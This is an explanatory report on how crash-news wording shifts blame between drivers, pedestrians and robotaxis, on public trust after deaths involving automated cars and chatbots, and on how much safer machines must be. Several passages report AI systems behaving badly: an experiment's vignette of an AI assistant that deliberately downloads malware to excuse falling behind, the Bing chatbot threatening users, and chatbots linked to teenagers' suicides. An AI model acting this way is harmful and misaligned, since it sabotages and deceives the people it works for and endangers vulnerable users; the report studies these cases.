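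In *Language Matters*, von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany. In all three of their articles, a driver kills a man on a city street. The first used wording typical of German newspapers, with the headline "Pedestrian hit by car – dead" under the label "Accident". The second had the headline "Driver hits pedestrian – dead" under the label "Collision". In the third, readers also learned that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year, that the place had no pedestrian crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit.

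Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and anything else. They also chose suitable penalties for the driver, assuming a court had convicted him.

| Article | Driver's share | Pedestrian's share | Other causes | Would take away the driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% | 29.8% |
| Driver named | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% | 35.8% |
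| Driver named, with context | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% | 49.0% |

Readers of the usual wording held the dead man more responsible than the driver, although all they knew about his conduct was that he had been on the road "for as yet unknown reasons". When the wording named the driver, readers held the driver more responsible than the dead man. The change in the driver's share of responsibility is small (d = 0.20), about the size of the gap between self-driving cars and human drivers in some of the experiments on blame.

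The context had a larger effect, but part of that effect wasn't due to wording. Someone who learns that drivers on Talstraße often speed has reason to suspect that this one did too. The third article also left out a line from the other two saying that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian. Comparing the first two articles is therefore a better way to measure the effect of wording alone.

We also can't tell which article gave readers the most accurate view, because the crash was invented and had no true division of responsibility. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola conclude that the usual wording shifts responsibility towards pedestrians. But their results fit equally well with the driver-focused wording shifting too much responsibility towards drivers.

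The effect may have been larger in the United States. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists based on the American experiment, reports a 30% reduction in blame for the victim when the text focused on the driver. In Germany, the pedestrian's share fell by 4.5 points, a relative drop of about 9%. One possible reason is that the American article with the usual wording mentioned the man's dark clothing, while none of the German articles did.

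### How the wording works

The passive voice is one of several habits of crash reporting that can hide the driver. Changing "a driver hit a cyclist" to "a cyclist was hit by a driver" makes the sentence about the cyclist instead of the driver, and the writer can then shorten it to "a cyclist was hit," which leaves the driver out entirely. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola cite research suggesting that readers hold a person more responsible when the sentence is about that person. An earlier analysis found passive verbs in 69% of German crash reports.

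Another way to word a report is to name the car instead of the driver, as about two thirds of the German reports did. This habit is so familiar that we hardly notice it. In *Research*, a Rutgers University article about the American experiment, Hannigan (2021) asks why we say that a car hit a person but never that a hammer hit a person.

"Accident" can suggest bad luck that nobody could have prevented, while "collision" can prompt readers to ask who collided with whom. The German word *Unfall* probably suggests bad luck more strongly than "accident" does. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola mention a study suggesting that "accident" affects English speakers' views about prevention less than critics of the word suppose.

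A report can also treat a crash as an isolated event or as part of a pattern. Among German readers who blamed something other than the two people involved, about 65% of those given the usual wording mentioned things like bad weather or darkness. Only 26% of those told about the wider pattern did, and more of them mentioned the road itself, such as its lack of traffic lights.

The researchers changed several of these things at once, so we don't know how much each contributes. Replacing "accident" with "collision" might have no effect by itself.

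### When the car is the driver

The sentence "a car hit a man" doesn't mention the driver if a person was driving, but it does if the car was a robotaxi, because the car was driving itself. The effect that Goddard and colleagues found may therefore not apply to robotaxis. This is an inference from the wording, since both experiments involved only human drivers.

A sentence about a self-driving car can still leave out the people involved. "A self-driving Uber killed a woman" would omit Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to be watching the road in Tempe, and the managers who had removed the second employee from the car. "A Waymo hit a child" is ambiguous because Waymo is the name of both the car and the company, so some readers may think of a machine making a mistake and others of a business taking a risk.

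The label a report gives the car could matter even more. When Pöllänen and colleagues described a crash to Australians, participants blamed the person using a semi-autonomous car about twice as much as the person using a fully autonomous one. A reporter who calls a partly automated Tesla "self-driving" may lead readers to excuse a driver who should have been watching the road. "Autopilot" in a headline might do the same, particularly if nobody has established that the system was on. To test this, researchers could give people the same crash report with the label "Autopilot", "driver-assistance system" or no label.

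### An AI as the subject of the sentence

In the closest experiment on AI, Petersen and Almor's *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In one version, the AI is an agent that "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the other, it is a tool that a company designed, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated" by it.

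Students who had little experience with AI held it more responsible when the wording made it the agent (p = .032), but those with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor suggest that people who don't know how AI works are more inclined to think of it as a person if the wording encourages them to.

The researchers also conclude that this wording makes readers hold the company less responsible, but the average ratings don't show this.

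| Who was rated, from 1 to 100 | AI as agent | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |

The company's average rating was slightly higher when the AI was the agent. Petersen and Almor reached the opposite conclusion using a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience with AI. They argue that averages are misleading here because the ratings clustered at points such as 0, 50 and 100. That is a fair reason to use a different method, but the result appears only in the model and comes from 122 students, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

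The two stories differ in content as well as grammar. Only one includes the statement that the AI "made an error", so its readers had an extra reason to hold the AI responsible.

Research on robots also suggests that the effect of wording depends on readers' experience. Petersen and Almor describe a study in which factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike if they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than if they read that "UR-5" was in idle mode. A similar study with technology students found no such effect.

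### Headlines about a death in Dallas

Late on 7 August 2026, an SUV driver hit a man crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas. *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The SUV was travelling at 35 miles per hour in a 30 zone, and the impact threw the man about 30 feet into the opposite lane, where he hit the left rear side of an empty Waymo robotaxi. The Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 miles per hour to 5. Templeton thinks the second impact is very unlikely to have been the main cause of death.

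The local station FOX 4 first used the headline *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, then changed it to *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026). CBS News also gave the events in the order they happened, while Alvarez, writing for a trade publication, put Waymo first and added "not at fault" in brackets. A law firm, Joel A. Gordon & Associates, used the headline *1 Killed in Dallas Pedestrian Accident at Maple Avenue and Lucas Drive*.

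| Headline | Whom or what it is about | Vehicles mentioned | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX 4, first version | The pedestrian | "2 vehicles, including Waymo" | None |
| Ardary, for FOX 4 | The pedestrian | "SUV" and "Waymo" | SUV, then Waymo |
| CBS News | The man who died | "Car" and "Waymo" | Car, then Waymo |
| Alvarez | Waymo | "Waymo" | None |
| Templeton | A "Waymo fatality" | "Waymo" | None |
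| Joel A. Gordon & Associates | The person who died | None | None |

FOX 4's first headline is the most misleading. Someone who read only the headline would think that two vehicles, one of them a robotaxi, had run the man down. The article explained that he had hit the Waymo after the first vehicle struck him. FOX 4 corrected the headline within about four hours, but the web address still contains the old wording. CBS News was similarly inconsistent. Its article had a clear headline, but the web address for its video describes the man as "struck by car and driverless Waymo".

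None of the six headlines mentions the person driving the SUV. Two refer to an "SUV" or a "car", the habit von Schneidemesser and Caviola describe. Waymo's name appears in five. A reader skimming them would remember the company whose car had almost stopped, and might not realise that a human driver was involved.

"Involved" is accurate but vague, because it covers both a car that runs somebody over and a car that somebody is thrown against. People or software summarising the story can also turn it into a stronger claim. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), covers San Francisco and Dallas and includes "involvement in a fatal collision" among the harms that Waymo's cars "have caused". The entry doesn't date the collision, but it is probably this one.

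Similar headlines appeared after two other crashes that summer. In Los Angeles, a car hit a woman, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) omits the fact that the other car hit her. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* gives the same events in order, but its headline is very long. In Denver, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, made the Waymo the subject of the headline but included the police statement that it was not at fault.

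These examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show that the press is biased against Waymo. An editor also has an ordinary reason to put "Waymo" in a headline, because the robotaxi makes the crash unusual. But an editor can mention the Waymo and still make clear which vehicle hit the pedestrian first, as CBS News did.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. KQED's headline included the words "Robotaxi Strikes Child". Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that one of its vehicles "made contact with a young pedestrian".

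That sentence makes the vehicle the subject of the impact, but the more detailed description after it does not. The child "suddenly entered the roadway", the technology "immediately detected" her and the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its driving system, "braked hard". These verbs are all active, but the impact is described in the passive, with the car slowing down "before contact was made". Each statement may be true, but the description makes the machine the subject of its good actions and not of the impact.

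The company also compared its car's impact speed, under 6 miles per hour, with the 14 miles per hour it estimated for a fully attentive human driver. A car moving at 14 miles per hour has more than five times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 6.

Nobody can observe what a human driver would have done, so the figure of 14 comes from a model. Such a model depends on assumptions about the driver's speed, reaction time and braking force. Peer reviewers who approve a general model haven't necessarily checked how the company applied it to this crash.

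A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reaction time. If a car brakes steadily from a speed v₀, its speed v after a distance s is given by

v² = v₀² − 2as

where a is how quickly it slows down. Suppose that both the robotaxi and the human driver approach at 17 miles per hour (7.6 metres per second) and brake hard, at 7 metres per second squared. To hit the girl at 6 miles per hour, the robotaxi must have been braking for the last 3.6 metres. To hit her at 14, the human driver must have been braking for only the last 1.3 metres. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers the difference in 0.3 seconds.

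On these assumptions, Waymo is claiming that its car started braking 0.3 seconds before an attentive person would have. This is quite believable, since people need time to react. But small changes in reaction time matter. If the person had started braking a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been about 12 miles per hour, and a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16.

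The assumption about speed matters even more. A driver who had slowed to 10 miles per hour because children were arriving at school would have stopped before reaching the girl, given the same distance, reaction time and brakes. Waymo may well be right that an attentive person driving at 17 miles per hour would have hit her harder, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly.

According to NHTSA (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were near the crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind an SUV. The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The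 Waymo was well under the limit. A cautious driver might have gone slower still there, though many human drivers would have gone faster or been looking at their phones.

The NTSB's account confirms the approach speed of 17 miles per hour, but it doesn't give an impact speed or a probable cause.

### Do comparisons with human drivers change readers' minds?

It is unclear whether such comparisons change whom readers blame. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment on a related question, whether people would want to use a self-driving car. They predicted that crash statistics for self-driving cars would put people off, but that showing the same statistics alongside those for human drivers would make people more willing to use one. Even if that is right, someone could consider self-driving cars safe enough to use and still blame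 one for hitting a child.

Two experiments on legal judgments come closer to measuring blame. In one, when mock jurors were told how often an AI was wrong, they were less inclined to find a radiologist culpable for missing something the AI had spotted, so statistics can affect how people judge a single case. In the other, by Rachlinski and Wistrich, judges assigned a taxi company more of the fault when the taxi was driving itself, even though they had read that self-driving taxis and human taxi drivers have similar accident rates. The gap might have been wider without that information, but the experiment had no comparison group of judges who didn't receive it.

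Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica was about what would have happened in one crash, and readers may treat that differently from a crash rate. They can't check it, and it came from the company whose car hit the child. It may reassure some readers and sound like an excuse to others. Researchers could test this by giving people the story without the comparison, with it attributed to Waymo, or with it attributed to the NTSB.

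### What a fair report would state

A fair report on the Dallas death might begin like this:

> The driver of an SUV hit a man crossing Maple Avenue late on Friday, throwing him about 30 feet into the side of an empty Waymo robotaxi. The man later died in hospital. According to early accounts from police and Waymo, the SUV was going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and the robotaxi had slowed to about 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault.

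This wording names both the human and the machine driver and puts the events in order. It mentions the Waymo because readers would reasonably want to know about it, and it gives a source for the speeds because investigators might later correct them. FOX 4's reporters probably didn't have all these details on the first morning, but they knew which vehicle had hit the man first.

A headline can name the driver without accusing him. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola point out that "driver hits pedestrian" would be accurate even if the pedestrian had been walking on a motorway. "Robotaxi strikes child" would likewise be accurate whoever was at fault. But their experiment suggests that some readers will take such wording as an accusation, so a reporter should quickly add whatever is known about fault.

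FOX 4 also reported that the man was crossing outside a crosswalk. In *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues advise reporters who include this detail to check whether a crosswalk was nearby and to mention that crossing elsewhere is legal in many places. They also recommend giving the number of local crashes, injuries or deaths.

A fair comparison of robotaxi and human crashes accounts for the miles driven and counts the same kinds of crash for both. As IIHS explains, companies have had to log minor scrapes that people often don't report, so a reporter who compared the raw totals would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

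A fair report of the Santa Monica crash would include Waymo's estimate of 14 miles per hour, identify it as the company's own, and explain that it assumes a human driver going at the same speed. It would also mention the school, the time of day and the lower speed limit that had just ended. After a crash in a partly automated car, the most important facts are whether the system was on and whether the driver was supposed to be watching the road. If nobody knows yet whether the system was on, the report should make that clear before using a word like "Autopilot" in the headline.

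## What happens to trust and policy after a deadly accident is reported?

A deadly accident can cut trust in self-driving cars by 10 points or more within weeks, but the effect has usually faded. Some well-publicised incidents have barely changed poll results. Governments have mostly acted against the company or product involved, and in the Cruise case the company's dealings with regulators mattered at least as much as the crash.

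### From one machine to all machines

Spillover happens when one member's action changes how people view the whole group. Manoli and colleagues tested it in two experiments about an office assistant. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers get into trouble over the delays. In the other, the assistant downloads ordinary software and keeps working. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's whole group was to do various immoral things.

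In the first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant and rated other assistants of the same kind. In the second, 684 people read about an AI or human assistant called Ezal and rated AIs or humans in general.

| Group rated | After neutral behaviour | After sabotage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
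| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The difference between chatbot and human assistants could have been due to chance (p = .07). But Ezal's sabotage lowered people's opinion of AIs in general and barely changed their opinion of humans in general, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard.

That seems too strong. Participants already expected quite a lot of bad behaviour from humans, and even after the sabotage they rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally. People also know far more humans than AI systems, so one bad case should change their view of AI more. Suppose someone has come across 10 AI systems and 1,000 people, and 10% of each group misbehaved. One more bad case in each raises the rate to 18% (2 in 11) for AI and 10.1% (101 in 1,001) for people.

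The first experiment is more relevant to robotaxis, because a taxi driver is more naturally compared with other taxi drivers than with all of humanity. It found no clear difference. Manoli and colleagues also studied deliberate sabotage in which nobody died. They asked for ratings immediately, so we don't know how long the spillover lasts.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found a more consistent difference in 13 studies of government services with 3,724 people. In one study, participants read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person cut a disabled Arkansas woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely a different algorithm or person, in Kentucky, was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and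 among people who worked or had trained in technology.

None of the main studies included people who hadn't read about a failure, so participants may have already expected more mistakes from algorithms. But that wouldn't easily explain why the gap almost vanished (4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person) when Longoni and colleagues told participants that different states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

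This suggests that people generalise because they assume all algorithms are similar. That assumption is reasonable for two Waymos running the same software, but much less so for a Waymo and a Tesla.

### Opinion before and after real crashes

The first widely reported death in a car using Tesla's Autopilot had little effect on opinion. The crash happened in May 2016 and became news at the end of June. According to Fortune (2016), a survey in mid-July found that interest in self-driving technology had fallen by about 3 percentage points in six weeks, while awareness of it had risen by about 10.

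The Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018 had a much larger effect. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* compares a poll from that January with one that ended on 1 April, each of about 2,200 adults. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, and the share who thought them safer fell from 33% to 27%. These changes are too large to be due to chance.

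They may not be entirely due to the Uber crash, though. Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in California and killed its driver. By the second poll, 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often lumps the two kinds of car together.

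The American motoring organisation AAA has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figures in the table come from *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018), Teslarati (2024) and InsideEVs.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
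| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise crash | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The share of people afraid of self-driving cars rose by 10 points after Herzberg's death, but it was still lower than in early 2017, before a self-driving test car had killed anyone. The increase lasted at least a year. In early 2019, AAA put the share at 71%, and Insurance Journal (2019) reported that only 19% of people would be comfortable putting family members in a self-driving car. By 2021, the share who were afraid had fallen well below its level before the crash.

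The largest later increase in fear, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, didn't follow any single famous death, and fear didn't rise after the Cruise crash. This timing only loosely fits the explanation given by AAA's head of automotive research, who blamed high-profile crashes for the low level of trust.

Fear can also fall without trust rising, if more people are unsure. In April 2018, just after the Uber crash, 20% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 7% were unsure. In 2025, 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure, so both fear and trust were lower than in 2018.

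Studies of social media also suggest that the reaction fades, but they cover different groups of people, so they don't show one group recovering from a shock. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018) compared comments on videos about self-driving cars from the months before and after the Uber crash, and reported growing concern about safety. *Investigating The Impacting Factors on The Public's Attitudes Towards Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) analysed more than 30,000 tweets a month from January 2019 onwards and found that their average tone was stable and slightly positive. It suggested that the sharpest monthly drop may have been related to COVID-19.

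Over a longer period, trust in a type of automated car has little relation to the number of deaths involving it. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' trust in partly automated cars rose over those years, while trust in self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis fell. Yet most road deaths in the incident databases involved partly automated cars. The foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes may have reduced trust, but it didn't test this explanation. Drivers may also have come to trust lane-keeping and automatic braking because their own cars now have them.

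### The latest polls

Most Americans remain wary of driverless cars. In an October 2025 Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald, 13% thought such cars were the safest option, down from 18% in 2018, although the share who expected them to be common within five years had risen from 19% to 31%. In a YouGov poll, 74% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, and 78% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, the British were the most uneasy, at 73%.

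But Americans have recently become more enthusiastic about driverless cars. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found in March 2025 that 26% were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the cars' development. The figure was 25% in YouGov's September poll and 32% in its *Driverless Cars* (2026), from May. Between the last two polls, a Waymo killed a cat called KitKat, robotaxis blocked San Francisco's streets during a power cut and another Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica. Enthusiasm might have grown faster without these incidents, but they didn't turn the public against the cars.

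People can also think less of a company while becoming more willing to use its product. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' general impression of Waymo got worse during 2026, even as more of them considered using it.

The largest difference in comfort is between people who have ridden in a driverless car and those who haven't. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Overall, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable.

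People who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them, so it helps to look at people who only live near them. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that acceptance is higher in cities where Waymo operates, although Waymo may choose cities where people are already keen. Los Angeles is a counterexample. Waymo has operated there for years, but MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents surveyed had used a driverless ride service in the previous year and that most doubted its safety. Seeing the cars may build much less trust than riding in one.

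### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

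The next day, Cruise employees met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The officials said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that they had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but a bad internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists.

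| Date | What followed |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops driverless service across the country |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigns |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits to filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
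| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |

Both penalties were for Cruise's reports, and the timing also suggests that concealment mattered. The public knew on 3 October that a robotaxi had run over a badly injured woman, but the DMV let Cruise keep operating for another three weeks. Alvarez cites Brad Templeton's view that Cruise wasn't at fault for the first collision and that its handling of the aftermath contributed to the company's closure.

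However, the fact that Cruise left out, that its car had driven off with somebody trapped underneath, was itself a serious safety problem. The DMV said it suspended Cruise both because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented their safety. If Cruise had been honest, it might still have faced a recall and a shorter suspension. The DMV had already asked the company to halve its fleet in August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. When General Motors gave up on robotaxis, it cited the cost and growing competition.

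In the Dallas death in August 2026, as in the Cruise case, another driver threw a pedestrian against a robotaxi. The cases differ in both what the car did and how open the company was. The Waymo had almost stopped and didn't drag anyone, and Alvarez reports that the company quickly gave police and the public the car's speed and detection distance. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers could give people four versions of the Cruise story, varying whether the car drags the pedestrian and whether the company volunteers the full video or holds part of it back.

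Regulators depend on robotaxi companies for crash reports and mileage, so a company that leaves out one important fact gives them reason to doubt everything else it has told them. Reacting strongly to a company's concealment isn't a double standard, because people also condemn human drivers who flee, like the one who first hit the woman in San Francisco.

California's regulators didn't treat every robotaxi company like Cruise. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco, and in March 2024 the state allowed it to expand there and into Los Angeles.

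### Deaths linked to chatbots

Chatbots don't need a permit, so no agency could suspend one after a chatbot-linked death. Families have sued instead, and the companies and state legislatures have also responded.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, and seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Families were still suing OpenAI that December, as KQED reported.

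The companies changed their products during the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which had been the main reason for using them.

New laws came quickly too. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. A similar California law, which Garcia had campaigned for, took effect in January 2026. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law but on the same day vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

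As with Cruise, some of the anger is about the companies' conduct. The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed the release of the model their son used and cut its safety testing short. OpenAI denies causing his death and argues that he misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of use. Legislatures can act before a court settles such a dispute, which is one reason the laws came before any verdict.

### Would a deadly accident be a "warning shot"?

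Some people who worry about much larger dangers from AI expect a smaller disaster to act as a warning shot and lead the public to demand regulation. Political scientists call such an event a "focusing event". It puts a problem in the news, shows everyone that others are worried too, and gives politicians a reason to act immediately.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted users in early 2023, argues that such scares can change minds. Its examples are Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, and Russ Roberts, a podcast host who had been sceptical of the dangers. Both became more concerned. These are only two people, and the Bing incident involved no deaths. The essay also warns that scares could divide the public, as happened with climate change, when some Americans grew more sceptical even as scientists came to agree.

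The main objection to the idea that deadly accidents lead to regulation is that people often don't understand a disaster while it is happening. If a medical AI recommended slightly wrong doses in 50 hospitals, each hospital might at first suspect a faulty pump or a careless nurse. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people would have stopped following the story, and some would reject the finding. The next such report would then seem less shocking. On this view, an accident leads to regulation only if people already understand the danger and somebody has a remedy ready.

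The Uber crash supports parts of both arguments. Public opinion shifted within two weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests. But later that year Waymo began charging passengers for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, so the state hadn't turned against the technology. In Congress, the House had already passed a bill to let companies deploy more self-driving cars that didn't meet every existing safety standard, and several senators were blocking it over safety. After Herzberg's death, one of the bill's sponsors told Morning Consult that Congress "must quickly pass legislation to ensure safe testing and deployment." Supporters and opponents of the bill could both cite her death. The bill never became law, and Congress didn't pass a stricter one either.

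The chatbot cases are the best evidence that deaths can lead to new laws. The cause was disputed, which fits the objection, but two large states passed laws anyway. It probably helped that the victims were children, that their parents had transcripts and were willing to testify, and that the remedy was easy to describe. But the laws cover only companion chatbots, not the more powerful systems that people hoping for a warning shot usually have in mind.

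There is some evidence that people get used to accidents. Trust in partly automated cars rose despite dozens of deaths, and enthusiasm for driverless cars grew after a winter of bad publicity. But people may still notice the risk and have decided that the benefits are worth it. The public can also want more regulation without a disaster. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

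None of these accidents killed many people at once, so we can't tell from them how the public would react to an AI disaster with thousands of victims. The number of deaths may not be the best predictor of the response. Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, yet it changed nuclear policy far more than any of these deaths has changed AI policy, probably in part because the United States already had a nuclear regulator with the power to shut reactors down.

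## How much safer must a machine be, and is the higher bar justified?

In surveys, people tend to want self-driving cars to be about four or five times as safe as human drivers. Some margin of safety is reasonable while a machine's record is short. But a permanent demand for such a large margin is hard to defend, because people would keep dying in crashes that moderately safer cars could have prevented.

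### Four or five times as safe

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. One group judged the risks of human driving and another those of self-driving cars. Participants read a series of death rates, such as one person in every 10,000 per year, and rated each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". None of them were asked how much safer a self-driving car should be.

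The researchers counted "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance. Fewer people accepted higher death rates, and the answers closely followed a logarithmic curve:

share who accept = a − b × log(death rate)

The researchers estimated a and b from the answers. On this curve, every tenfold rise in the death rate lowers the share of people who accept it by the same number of percentage points. The curve also gives the death rate that a given share of people, say half, would accept. Dividing the rate they accept for human drivers by the rate they accept for self-driving cars shows how many times safer they want the machine to be.

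Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

| Deaths per person per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from human drivers | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 450,000 |
| How many times as safe the machine must be | 4.2 | 4.5 |
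| Actual death rate on the roads | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 12,000 |

Most participants wouldn't accept the death rate from human drivers either. The actual rate was about 90 times the rate that half of participants would accept in China, and about 8 times in South Korea. Yet people in both countries use the roads every day. Participants seem to have described the level of risk they would like rather than the level they put up with, so the ratio between the rates they would accept from human drivers and from machines is more informative than either rate alone.

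Liu and colleagues told 120 young South Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated its risks about as acceptable as an earlier group had rated those of an average human taxi driver (4.61 and 4.62 out of ten). The self-driving taxi still frightened them more. The researchers didn't test a taxi that was only twice as safe, which people might have found just as acceptable.

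Being five times as safe means having 80% fewer deaths. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they may meet this bar if the reduction in deaths is as large. Most Americans still say they wouldn't be comfortable riding in a driverless car.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

A car that is slightly safer than the average driver doesn't appeal to someone who thinks he is much safer than average. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out that if only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only 2% will want such a car.

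Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 1,745 Americans about rides from Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Even fewer people in a comparison group would ride with a human driver who was 10% safer than average. Participants were stricter with the machine only at higher levels of safety, such as 75% or 90% safer than average.

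Half of the participants thought that at least 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove like them. Those who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more from a self-driving car. The same pattern appeared in a second survey, in which 896 people ranked their own safety among American drivers. The typical participant claimed to be safer than 76% of them.

To test whether this overconfidence causes the high demands, Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those participants ranked their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for those who weren't told. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not clearly less from self-driving cars. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some people might also tend to choose high numbers both for their own driving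 and for the safety they require, without one causing the other.

People's overconfidence in their own driving is relevant to whether they should get into a self-driving car, but much less to whether the car should be on the road. A pedestrian is at risk from other people's driving, however well she drives.

### Radiology, and how the question changes the answer

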